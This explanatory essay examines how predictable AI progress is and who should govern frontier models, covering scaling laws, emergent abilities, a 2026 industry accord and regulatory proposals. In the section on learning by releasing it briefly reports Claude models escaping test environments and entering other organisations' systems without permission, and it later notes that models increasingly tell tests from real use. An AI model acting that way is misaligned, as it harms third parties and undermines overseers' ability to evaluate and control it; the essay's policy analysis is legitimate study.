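# How predictable is AI progress, and who should govern powerful AI systems?

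## What is being predicted, and why it bears on who governs

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect society. AI governance is the body of laws, institutions and company practices that determine how people build and use those systems. Both fields are involved in a dispute over how to govern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, called frontier developers, train these models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the best known. People on different sides of the dispute often start from the same observation, that the next frontier model may do things nobody expected. Some conclude that the developers should have authority over it, and some that public regulators should. Others would rely on ordinary law and better defences, or would slow or stop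 development until a wider public has decided.

A capability is something a model can do when well prompted and equipped, whether or not it normally does it, so a model can have one for months before any user finds it. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark becomes saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. A more basic measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Loss falls as developers increase training compute, the number of arithmetic operations they use to train a model. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or another score to compute, data or model size. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

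### What a forecast can be about

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes a research field of that name, defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. The outcome may be one system's answer to one question, or the state of the whole field several years ahead. Success at predicting outcomes at one scale carries over poorly to another. In the paper's example, six self-driving systems perform equally well on average, at 62.5%. One system's performance depends mainly on how winding the road is and another's mainly on fog, so a passenger who knows the route or the weather can judge in advance how the trip will go. Two others fail too irregularly for any simple rule to describe. An official who knew only the average would have no basis for deciding which cars to allow on a mountain road in fog.

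Forecasters try to predict four main things about frontier models. The first is the overall pace of progress on general measures, such as how fast loss falls or time horizons lengthen. The second is the particular abilities a coming model will have, such as breaking into a company's network. The third is the date when some model will cross a threshold that people have reason to fear. The fourth is the effects of people using the model, such as crimes, cures, lost jobs and new defences.

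Predicting when AI will reach a threshold is hard because someone has to define the threshold. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview from the Forecasting Research Institute, the forecaster Dan Mayland gives a 2% chance that by 2027 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. His main reason is that the institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, so a correct AI proof published in 2026 could not count by the end of 2027. The forecast therefore depends largely on the prize's rules. A law that took effect when models became "dangerous" would raise the same difficulty, because someone would have to define "dangerous".

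Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how far the four objects of prediction can diverge. The pace had looked steady for years. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that time horizons on its original tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, though the error margins for recent models were wide. Even the pace can surprise people who study it closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

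Mythos Preview's abilities were harder to predict from the trend. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic called the model's benchmark scores a "striking leap" over those of its previous frontier model.

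The date an AI capability arrives depends on where one draws the line. No model completed an expert-level hacking task in AISI's tests before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. It still failed a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems. Even after these tests, the model's effects on society were uncertain. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would get through good defences. The effects also depended partly on choices such as who could use the model. Anthropic at first limited access to a group of technology firms, a bank and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair weak points before such models spread.

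A forecaster in 2025 who knew about the seven-month doubling could have expected a stronger model by spring 2026 without knowing any of these particulars. The particulars may still have been foreseeable, since hacking draws heavily on coding skill and the institute had tracked cyber capabilities since 2023.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Four years earlier, when models were far weaker, Anthropic researchers argued that the pace of progress is easier to predict than the specific abilities it brings (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*). Loss on a broad body of text falls predictably as developers add data, compute and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and average performance across many tasks tends to improve with it. But nobody can say beforehand which specific capabilities a larger model will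 have, what people will ask of it or what it will answer. Any single task is a tiny part of everything the model might write, so performance on it can change fast while the overall average changes smoothly, much as seasons are easier to forecast than the weather on a given day.

Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model, behaved similarly on a multiple-choice benchmark of language understanding where guessing earns 25%. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Researchers use the term emergent abilities for abilities that appear abruptly on a given measure as models get larger and that nobody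 foresaw from smaller models. Ganguli and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations. In their experience, abrupt jumps occurred in only a minority of tasks, though they were not especially rare.

Other surprises came from inputs that nobody had thought to try. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic with the right prompts. In an experiment, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants from a Florida county and asked whether each would reoffend, a use of the models they opposed. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm designed to score that risk. When the description included race, the model's false-alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

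Accuracy in that experiment rose with model size, without a sudden jump. The surprise was that the ability existed at all. This matters for governance because it affects who is likely to discover an ability first. A developer that tests each larger model is well placed to catch a sudden jump in its ability to add numbers, but outside users, some of them ill-intentioned, may be the first to find an ability that appears only under an unusual prompt.

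The policy lessons followed from the combination. Predictable returns make large models a safer investment, and developers also have scientific and prestige motives, so Ganguli and colleagues expected more organisations to build and release models without knowing what they could do. They made five recommendations:

- Governments should help academics get computing power, so that people without a profit motive can study large models.
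- Developers should share methods of red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults before release.
- Companies and governments should try new forms of oversight, from outside bodies that can publicly censure a developer to board seats for civil society, and should turn voluntary good practice into standards and legislation.
- Funders should support better evaluation tools, including ones that search for unknown capabilities.
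- Researchers should study how often abrupt jumps occur, and whether anything signals them in advance.

These proposals move knowledge, and some power, outward from the developers. They stop short of naming one authority.

### Collingridge and Hayek

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this difficulty for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about or foresee them, and must still be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes the central passage: early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", and by the time they are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's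 example is the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed its design but could not have anticipated air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time these harms were obvious, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his advice, which was to keep several technical options open, curb the dogmatism of experts, and prefer many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI fits the last recommendation poorly, because it has only a few developers and relies on enormous data centres.

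Croy identified a weakness in this remedy. Making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and a person who can predict nothing cannot say how much to spend on it, or whether the coming mistakes will be bad enough to justify the expense. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy's answer is that prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could foresee the consequences of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car. AI also seems to be partly predictable. If the pace of progress is roughly known but the resulting abilities are not, a government can estimate how long it has to prepare without knowing exactly what to prepare for.

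Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem concerns facts that people already possess, but in scattered pieces. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the dispute over economic planning was about whether one central authority should plan or many people should plan separately. Much of the knowledge that matters is local and fleeting, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine stands idle. It cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the decision. Hayek also remarked that aggregates are far more stable than the details beneath them, which is close to what Ganguli and colleagues later found about loss. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", while prices supply the wider picture. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing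 to know why.

Hayek's argument does not simply support either regulators or developers. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. He called handing planning over to organised industries a halfway house that amounted to monopoly. How far his argument applies to frontier AI depends on how much of the relevant knowledge is held by a few laboratories rather than spread among users. It also depends on what prices reflect, and the price of access to a model may not reflect risks to third parties.

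Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2022 paper, has used both arguments to explain a change of policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalled that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take. Laws written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic favoured rules that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. By June 2026 Amodei judged the risks clear enough for binding rules, with compulsory testing and a power to block a model's release. By Collingridge's argument, that may already have been too late. Amodei also has a stake in the question, because the rules would bind his company.

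### From uncertainty to authority

In everyday argument the step from forecasting to governance is short: progress is unpredictable, so some actor X should govern. The stated premise mentions no actor, and would support a ministry as well as a company. To get from it to X, the argument needs at least four more premises, which usually go unspoken:

1. Progress in AI is unpredictable.
2. X learns of surprises first.
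3. X can act on them in time.
4. X will act in the public interest.
5. X is entitled to decide.
6. Therefore X should govern frontier models.

The opening premise is incomplete unless it states what is being predicted. If only AI's future abilities are uncertain, institutions can prepare on a schedule, but if the dates are uncertain too, they have to be ready all the time.

Developers are well placed to learn of surprises first because they test models before anyone else can use them, though the AI Dungeon players show that they don't always do so. Developers can also share this advantage with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who has continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff and could learn of a surprise almost as soon as the company does.

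Knowing about a dangerous ability early is of little use without the power to respond. A user who discovers one cannot withdraw the model. A developer can hold back its own model at once, but not a competitor's. This is a particular obstacle to pacing, the practice of deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. A legislature can bind every company in its jurisdiction, but Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act.

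The premise about the public interest concerns motives and the checks on them. Developers have commercial and prestige incentives to release models, as Ganguli and colleagues described. Many developers have responded by publishing a safety framework, a policy that states which capabilities would trigger which safeguards. A framework's value depends on whether the company follows it when doing so is expensive. Governments also have their own interests, including military advantage.

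A company could be well informed, quick and benevolent and still not be entitled to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. An elected government may be entitled to impose that risk but be slow and badly informed. If different actors meet different conditions for governing AI, it may be sensible to divide authority between them.

The views in the following sections rest on different premises from this list. The case for letting developers govern relies on their learning of surprises first and acting fastest. Supporters of public regulation distrust developers' motives, argue that public bodies are entitled to decide, and hope outside evaluators can supply the knowledge those bodies lack. Those who prefer resilience and ordinary law doubt that any single actor learns of surprises first, and those who want a halt doubt that anyone can act in time at the present pace. No measurement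 of AI can settle who is entitled to decide, but the other premises are factual claims, which later sections test against the record of scaling laws, trends and forecasts, and against what companies and governments have done.

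## The case for governance by developers

Supporters of governance by developers think that the companies that train frontier models should decide how to test them and when to release them or hold them back, while governments mostly watch. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies endorsed this arrangement in a joint declaration. The declaration, quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The fullest account of the reasoning, which predates the declaration, comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, though he now wants more than self-regulation.

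### What developers know and how fast they can act

A developer can test a model during training and for weeks or months before anyone outside has access. Its staff can switch off the model's refusals, examine the training data and read logs of what the model did. Outsiders usually see only the finished product, so the developer has a head start in noticing new abilities.

Developers also control more of the outcome than anyone else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. An inspector who arrives after training can reject the model but can't retrain it.

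Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company can rewrite an internal policy in weeks, and can rewrite it again if it turns out badly. In June 2026 Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He said that models that could hardly produce a coherent line of code four years earlier now wrote most of the code at the leading companies.

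A law written too early can also make a wrong guess permanent, and Anthropic worried in 2023 and 2024 that detailed rules might do this. It was concerned that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or misbehave on its own in ways that threatened humanity. If a legislature had required specific tests for these dangers then, companies might have had to keep running them long after researchers learned that they measured the wrong thing. There was also little political demand for rules, because AI resembled the latest consumer app to people who looked only at what it could do at the time.

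Anthropic therefore chose to support transparency requirements. Developers would have to disclose their procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents, and legislators could later use this evidence to write narrower and better rules. The company supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, then SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026, and argued for a similar federal standard. Amodei describes these measures as preserving options and preparing for a fast reaction later.

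This is a good argument against detailed early rules, but a weaker one for leaving authority with developers, since a disclosure law is itself public regulation. The decision that the transparency approach left to companies was what to do when a test went badly. Waiting for evidence is also riskier when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months and a legislature needs three years to pass a law, the models it regulates will have time horizons about 35 times as long as those of the models it studied. By June 2026, Amodei feared that governments' early actions were at least a year behind.

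### Learning by releasing

OpenAI instead responded to this uncertainty with what it calls iterative deployment, releasing models step by step so that society can learn from each before a stronger one arrives. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 essay on OpenAI's website, chief executive Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition to very capable AI is better than a sudden one because it gives people time to see the benefits and harms for themselves, the economy time to adapt, and governments time to work out what to regulate. The company also learns from each release, because laboratory tests cannot anticipate everything that people will do with a model.

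OpenAI had tried a cautious version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news. The company released the smallest version in February and the full model in November, and watched for misuse in between.

Iterative deployment is in tension with the claim that developers learn of surprises first, because it relies on users to find what the developer missed, much as players of AI Dungeon did with GPT-3. The developer's advantage is that it can collect reports from all its users and correct the model for everyone at once. For this to work, each release must be a small enough step that its harms are tolerable, and the developer must be able to withdraw the model. A company can do so if it runs the model only on its own servers, but not if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because it cannot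 recall the copies.

Some harms also occur before release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. Gradual release could not have protected the people affected in any of these cases, because the developers were still testing. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Altman told the television channel CNBC in September 2026 that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". He seemed to be accepting a wider duty of restraint.

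### How a safety framework works

A developer that intends to hold back dangerous models needs a way to decide which ones are dangerous. Developers write safety frameworks to try to make that decision before a finished product and a launch date create pressure to release.

The developer first chooses a threshold, an ability that would make its existing precautions inadequate. Suppose it chooses the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Its staff then test for that ability by having the model attack simulated networks. To find out what the model can do, they give it good tools and turn off its refusals, since a model that refuses to hack may still be able to.

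The framework specifies safeguards for a model that reaches the threshold. For hacking, these might include stronger protection against theft of the weights, filters that block requests for attacks, and checks on who may use the model. The company can't release the model until the safeguards are ready, and under a strict framework it may also have to stop training. The company chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and can amend any part of the framework.

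The procedure depends on forecasting because models improve between tests. Anthropic promised in its first framework, published in 2023, to test at least every three months. An ability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t/d* over *t* months. In three months, a time horizon that doubles every seven months therefore grows by a factor of about 1.35. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, it grows by a factor of about 1.8.

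Suppose that a developer regards a time horizon of 30 hours as dangerous and that its latest model scores 20. At the slower rate, the next test will find a horizon of about 27 hours, still below the threshold. At the faster rate, models will pass 30 hours after about two months, and the developer will have had a dangerous model for nearly a month before the next test. To avoid this, it needs a warning line below the threshold, and where that line belongs depends on the forecast. The line must be lower still if safeguards take time to build:

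| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth between tests three months apart | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| Warning line for a 30-hour threshold | about 22 hours | about 17 hours |
| Warning line if safeguards then take six months to build | about 12 hours | about 5 hours |

If a developer assumed the slower rate and the faster one was true, it would start building its safeguards far too late. Developers also have a commercial reason to assume the slower rate, because assuming the faster one would mean setting a lower warning line and paying for precautions sooner, on models that may not need them.

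The arithmetic also assumes smooth growth. General time horizon is only a stand-in for the abilities people fear, and a particular ability can jump, as GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition did. No margin calculated from average growth would have allowed for that. This uncertainty is therefore a reason to doubt the thresholds companies write for themselves, as well as detailed early laws. Companies can correct a bad threshold sooner, but the same freedom lets them relax one that has become inconvenient.

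### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Until September 2026, each developer had largely written its own promises. That month, Trump and the companies signed a declaration that gave those promises a common outline. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" in the declaration's title means AI in general. Trump prefers the term, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to use it.

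Besides Trump, the signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to webindia123, they committed each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls, during both training and use, to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological threats and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
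- An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the staff and from both sets of auditors, and to make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. They acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but said they would take the steps whether or not the law required it.

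The accord deals mainly with the checking stages of a safety framework. None of its four layers specifies a capability that would require a company to hold back a model, or a standard that its safeguards must meet. The signatories set no penalty for breaking the terms and made nobody responsible for enforcing them. Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore comply by hiring an auditor and letting it examine very little.

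Trump told reporters that he would name someone to oversee the accord, and spoke of a committee of about ten people. A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Such a body could embarrass a company that ignored the accord, but the accord does not let it impose penalties.

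The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Zuckerberg, who has kept Meta apart from calls for a slowdown, stressed that every company's board would independently review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

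Outside experts were also divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, also at the university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on companies to police themselves and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Rugaber and colleagues also observed that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The outside auditor and the board committee are probably the most useful parts, since they would inform people who did not build the model of bad news, though both still report to the company.

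### Conflict of interest and the race to the top

Twelve days before the signing, the communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that this kind of arrangement would fail. He was answering an essay in which Amodei proposed to slow AI development through embedded evaluators, joint action by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that competition. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

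Karpf expects such incentives to distort good intentions in predictable ways. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. Requiring every developer to adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already uses would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic.

Karpf's most detailed example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei had cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Karpf replies that supervisors are there only because the government requires it and threatens heavy fines. Karpf also sees a problem with how evaluators invited in by a company would be paid. If they earn what Anthropic's staff earn, the money will come from people deeply invested in the company. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf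 thinks the arrangement would probably be more like that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

The objection holds even if everyone acts in good faith, so it is hard to answer with assurances. It applies to the accord, under which each company chooses its own auditor. Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less convincing, because three months earlier Amodei had proposed that government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, including Anthropic's. A rule that suits Anthropic can still be a good one, but Anthropic's interest in it is a reason for someone else to check it.

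Amodei replies that competition can also improve conduct, an effect he calls the "race to the top". He means that a developer can show that a responsible practice is workable and then use market pressure to make rivals copy it, not that it should hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other developers can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can use Anthropic's risk analyses to judge the whole industry.

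Much of the pressure on companies to adopt responsible practices comes from recruitment. When a candidate joins because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to direct it.

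The evidence for a race to the top is Amodei's own recollection, and the accord shows how hard the claim is to test. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and by the end of the month five other companies had agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei counts this as the industry being urged towards similar steps. But the companies signed after a run of alarming incidents and at the president's invitation, and either the incidents or the invitation could explain their agreement without any race to the top. They also promised less than Anthropic had, since the accord has no provision for employee-like access.

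The mechanism probably works best for practices that recruits can see and that cost rivals little to copy. A published policy meets both conditions. Shelving a finished model may be very expensive, and outsiders may never learn of the test result that should have prompted it. Amodei concedes that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that it speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. He says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Whether developers in general have kept their commitments under pressure has to be judged from their record.

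The case for governance by developers assumes that they will act in the public interest even when doing so would mean losing their position, and this remains unproved. Their early knowledge and quick decisions are valuable only if the assumption holds, because a company that sees a danger first can also be the first to decide that it is acceptable. The race to the top gives a company reasons to behave well in front of recruits, customers and journalists, but none of these groups represents the people who would bear the risk. Even a company that won the race would therefore need some other justification for deciding on the public's behalf.

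## The case for public regulators and outside evaluators

Unlike a company, an elected government has a claim to decide on the public's behalf, because voters can remove it and courts can overrule it, at least within its own borders. Its weakness is that officials usually learn what a frontier model can do after the developer does. Proposals for public regulation differ mainly in how they would get this information from companies and what a regulator could then do with it.

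### Why frontier models might need their own rules

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early and detailed case for public regulation. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the case came partly from inside the industry. Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but expected it to fall short. They wanted rules for models that could do severe harm to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon.

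Advocates of public regulators and outside evaluators point to three problems. Dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, and the developer may fail to detect them. Even a model that its developer understands is hard to make safe once the public is using it, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Models also spread when a developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them or a rival reproduces the model, and whoever controls a copy can remove its safeguards.

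A rule that applied only to models already known to be dangerous would apply too late, because abilities can surprise everyone. Anderljung and colleagues would therefore cover any model that might turn out to be dangerous. As a first approximation, regulators could focus on models trained with compute above some very large threshold. They concede that their definition is too imprecise for a statute, and that good data or better algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute. They also leave out specialised systems, even deadly ones. In one experiment, researchers set a drug-discovery program to search for poisons, and it found more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. A narrower law can deal with such a program because its danger is easy to foresee.

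They propose three building blocks: safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Each block helps most with one of the problems, although they do not match blocks to problems themselves.

Disclosure rules are the most useful tool for dealing with unexpected abilities, because regulators cannot order the right test for an ability that nobody has imagined. They can require developers to register large models and report what they find, and they can protect employees who reveal what a company has left out of its reports. Officials then learn of an unexpected ability soon after the developer does.

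Standards address the difficulty of making a model safe in use. Under them, developers would assess each model's dangerous abilities and how well they can control it, and let outside experts scrutinise it. The results would determine whether the model could be released and with what restrictions, if any. If someone later discovered a new ability, the developer would have to repeat the assessment.

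Regulators need to enforce rules before a model is released, because a fine cannot bring back copies already in circulation. Anderljung and colleagues consider giving a supervisory authority power to punish violations, or requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps even to develop one. Licensing is the strongest of these tools and also the easiest to misuse. Established companies can handle the paperwork more easily than newcomers, and some of the paper's authors worked for established companies. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the risks of stifling innovation and of moving too slowly. They also suggest that developers might one day have to avoid large jumps in capability between successive models, which is close to what supporters of pacing asked for three years later.

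### Acting before the evidence is in

A regulator with all these powers would still have to decide when to use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work. If they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm. Regulations, like the technologies Collingridge worried about, can become too embedded to change.

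Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. This makes additional testing less helpful than one might expect. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold some of the relevant information.

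The report, the second in a series that governments commissioned in 2023, shows how quickly evidence about AI becomes outdated. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it covers work published before December 2025. By then, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months after the report appeared, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could sometimes complete AISI's 20-hour simulated attack. The two tests measure different things, but an official who relied on the half-hour figure would have been badly prepared for that model.

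Developers themselves have sometimes acted without conclusive evidence of danger. In 2025, several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A law could likewise require safeguards unless developers can rule out such a risk.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that acting too late and acting too early are often unequal mistakes. Complexity theory studies systems with many interacting parts, such as epidemics and financial markets, where a small failure can set off a chain of others. When harm spreads this way, delay multiplies it, while the cost of a precaution often grows only at a steady rate. Suppose that a fault in a widely used model exposes 100 organisations to attack and that the number doubles every week. If a regulator waits eight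 weeks for a complete study, the fault will expose 25,600 organisations. Over the same period, a precaution with a fixed weekly cost will have cost only eight times that amount.

The case for strong action can therefore weaken as information improves. Closing a border does most good before a disease has crossed it, when officials know least about the disease. Kolt and colleagues draw three recommendations for AI:

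- Regulators should have the staff and powers to intervene early and on a large scale, which may mean using automated tests where human inspectors cannot keep up.
- Rules should change as information arrives. Broad standards that leave room for judgement may work better than detailed rules that try to anticipate every case.
- Regulators should accept less evidence before they act. If interim results from red teaming reveal a dangerous ability, they should tighten a safety standard without waiting for the final results.

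The case for early action depends largely on whether a given harm spreads. A model that writes poor legal summaries does damage, but the damage does not double every week. Kolt and colleagues accept this, and say that regulators should consider how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, such as power grids or markets. Their comparison of the two kinds of cost also seems to favour early action too much, because a rule that keeps new companies out of a market can have effects that grow for years. Adaptable frameworks can also be short-lived. Trump revoked one that they list, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025.

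### Testing models like aircraft

By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence on hacking was conclusive. Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He expected biological dangers to follow soon, and thought serious risks from models acting on their own might come not long after.

Disclosure laws could not deal with this kind of danger, because a company can publish an alarming test result, comply fully with the law and still release the model. Amodei had supported such laws as preparation for binding rules, and he now thought it was time to adopt those rules.

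Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He thinks their regulator should imitate the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Frontier models would have to undergo technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that fell short of high safety standards. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised substantial money to support it.

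The comparison makes clear who would make the final decision, but the FAA could rely on well-established engineering. Its inspectors know how metal fatigues and how engines fail, and an aircraft doesn't behave differently when it is being inspected, as an AI system may. Tests for AI don't yet have such a foundation. The agency has also had trouble staying independent of the companies that know the most about the aircraft. It delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes of that aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Legal authority over an AI developer would not give a regulator the developer's expertise.

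### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue that legislatures lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical requirements, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They propose that a government decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every AI developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and could withdraw a licence.

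Hayek's objection to central planning has less force against this arrangement, because officials can recognise a good result without knowing which test works best. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of risky mortgage securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that gave those securities top grades. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by inspecting the regulators and removing bad ones.

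Judging regulators by outcomes works well for frequent harms and poorly for rare ones. If no catastrophe happens in *n* years of operation, statisticians can rule out only rates above roughly 3/*n* a year with 95% confidence. Ten developers could each operate for three years without a catastrophe, and those 30 combined years would still be compatible with a rate of one catastrophe per ten years of a company's operation. A government that relied on outcomes might therefore not discover a careless regulator until a disaster happened. For the worst risks, it would have to judge the regulator's methods, which requires the expertise it was trying to buy.

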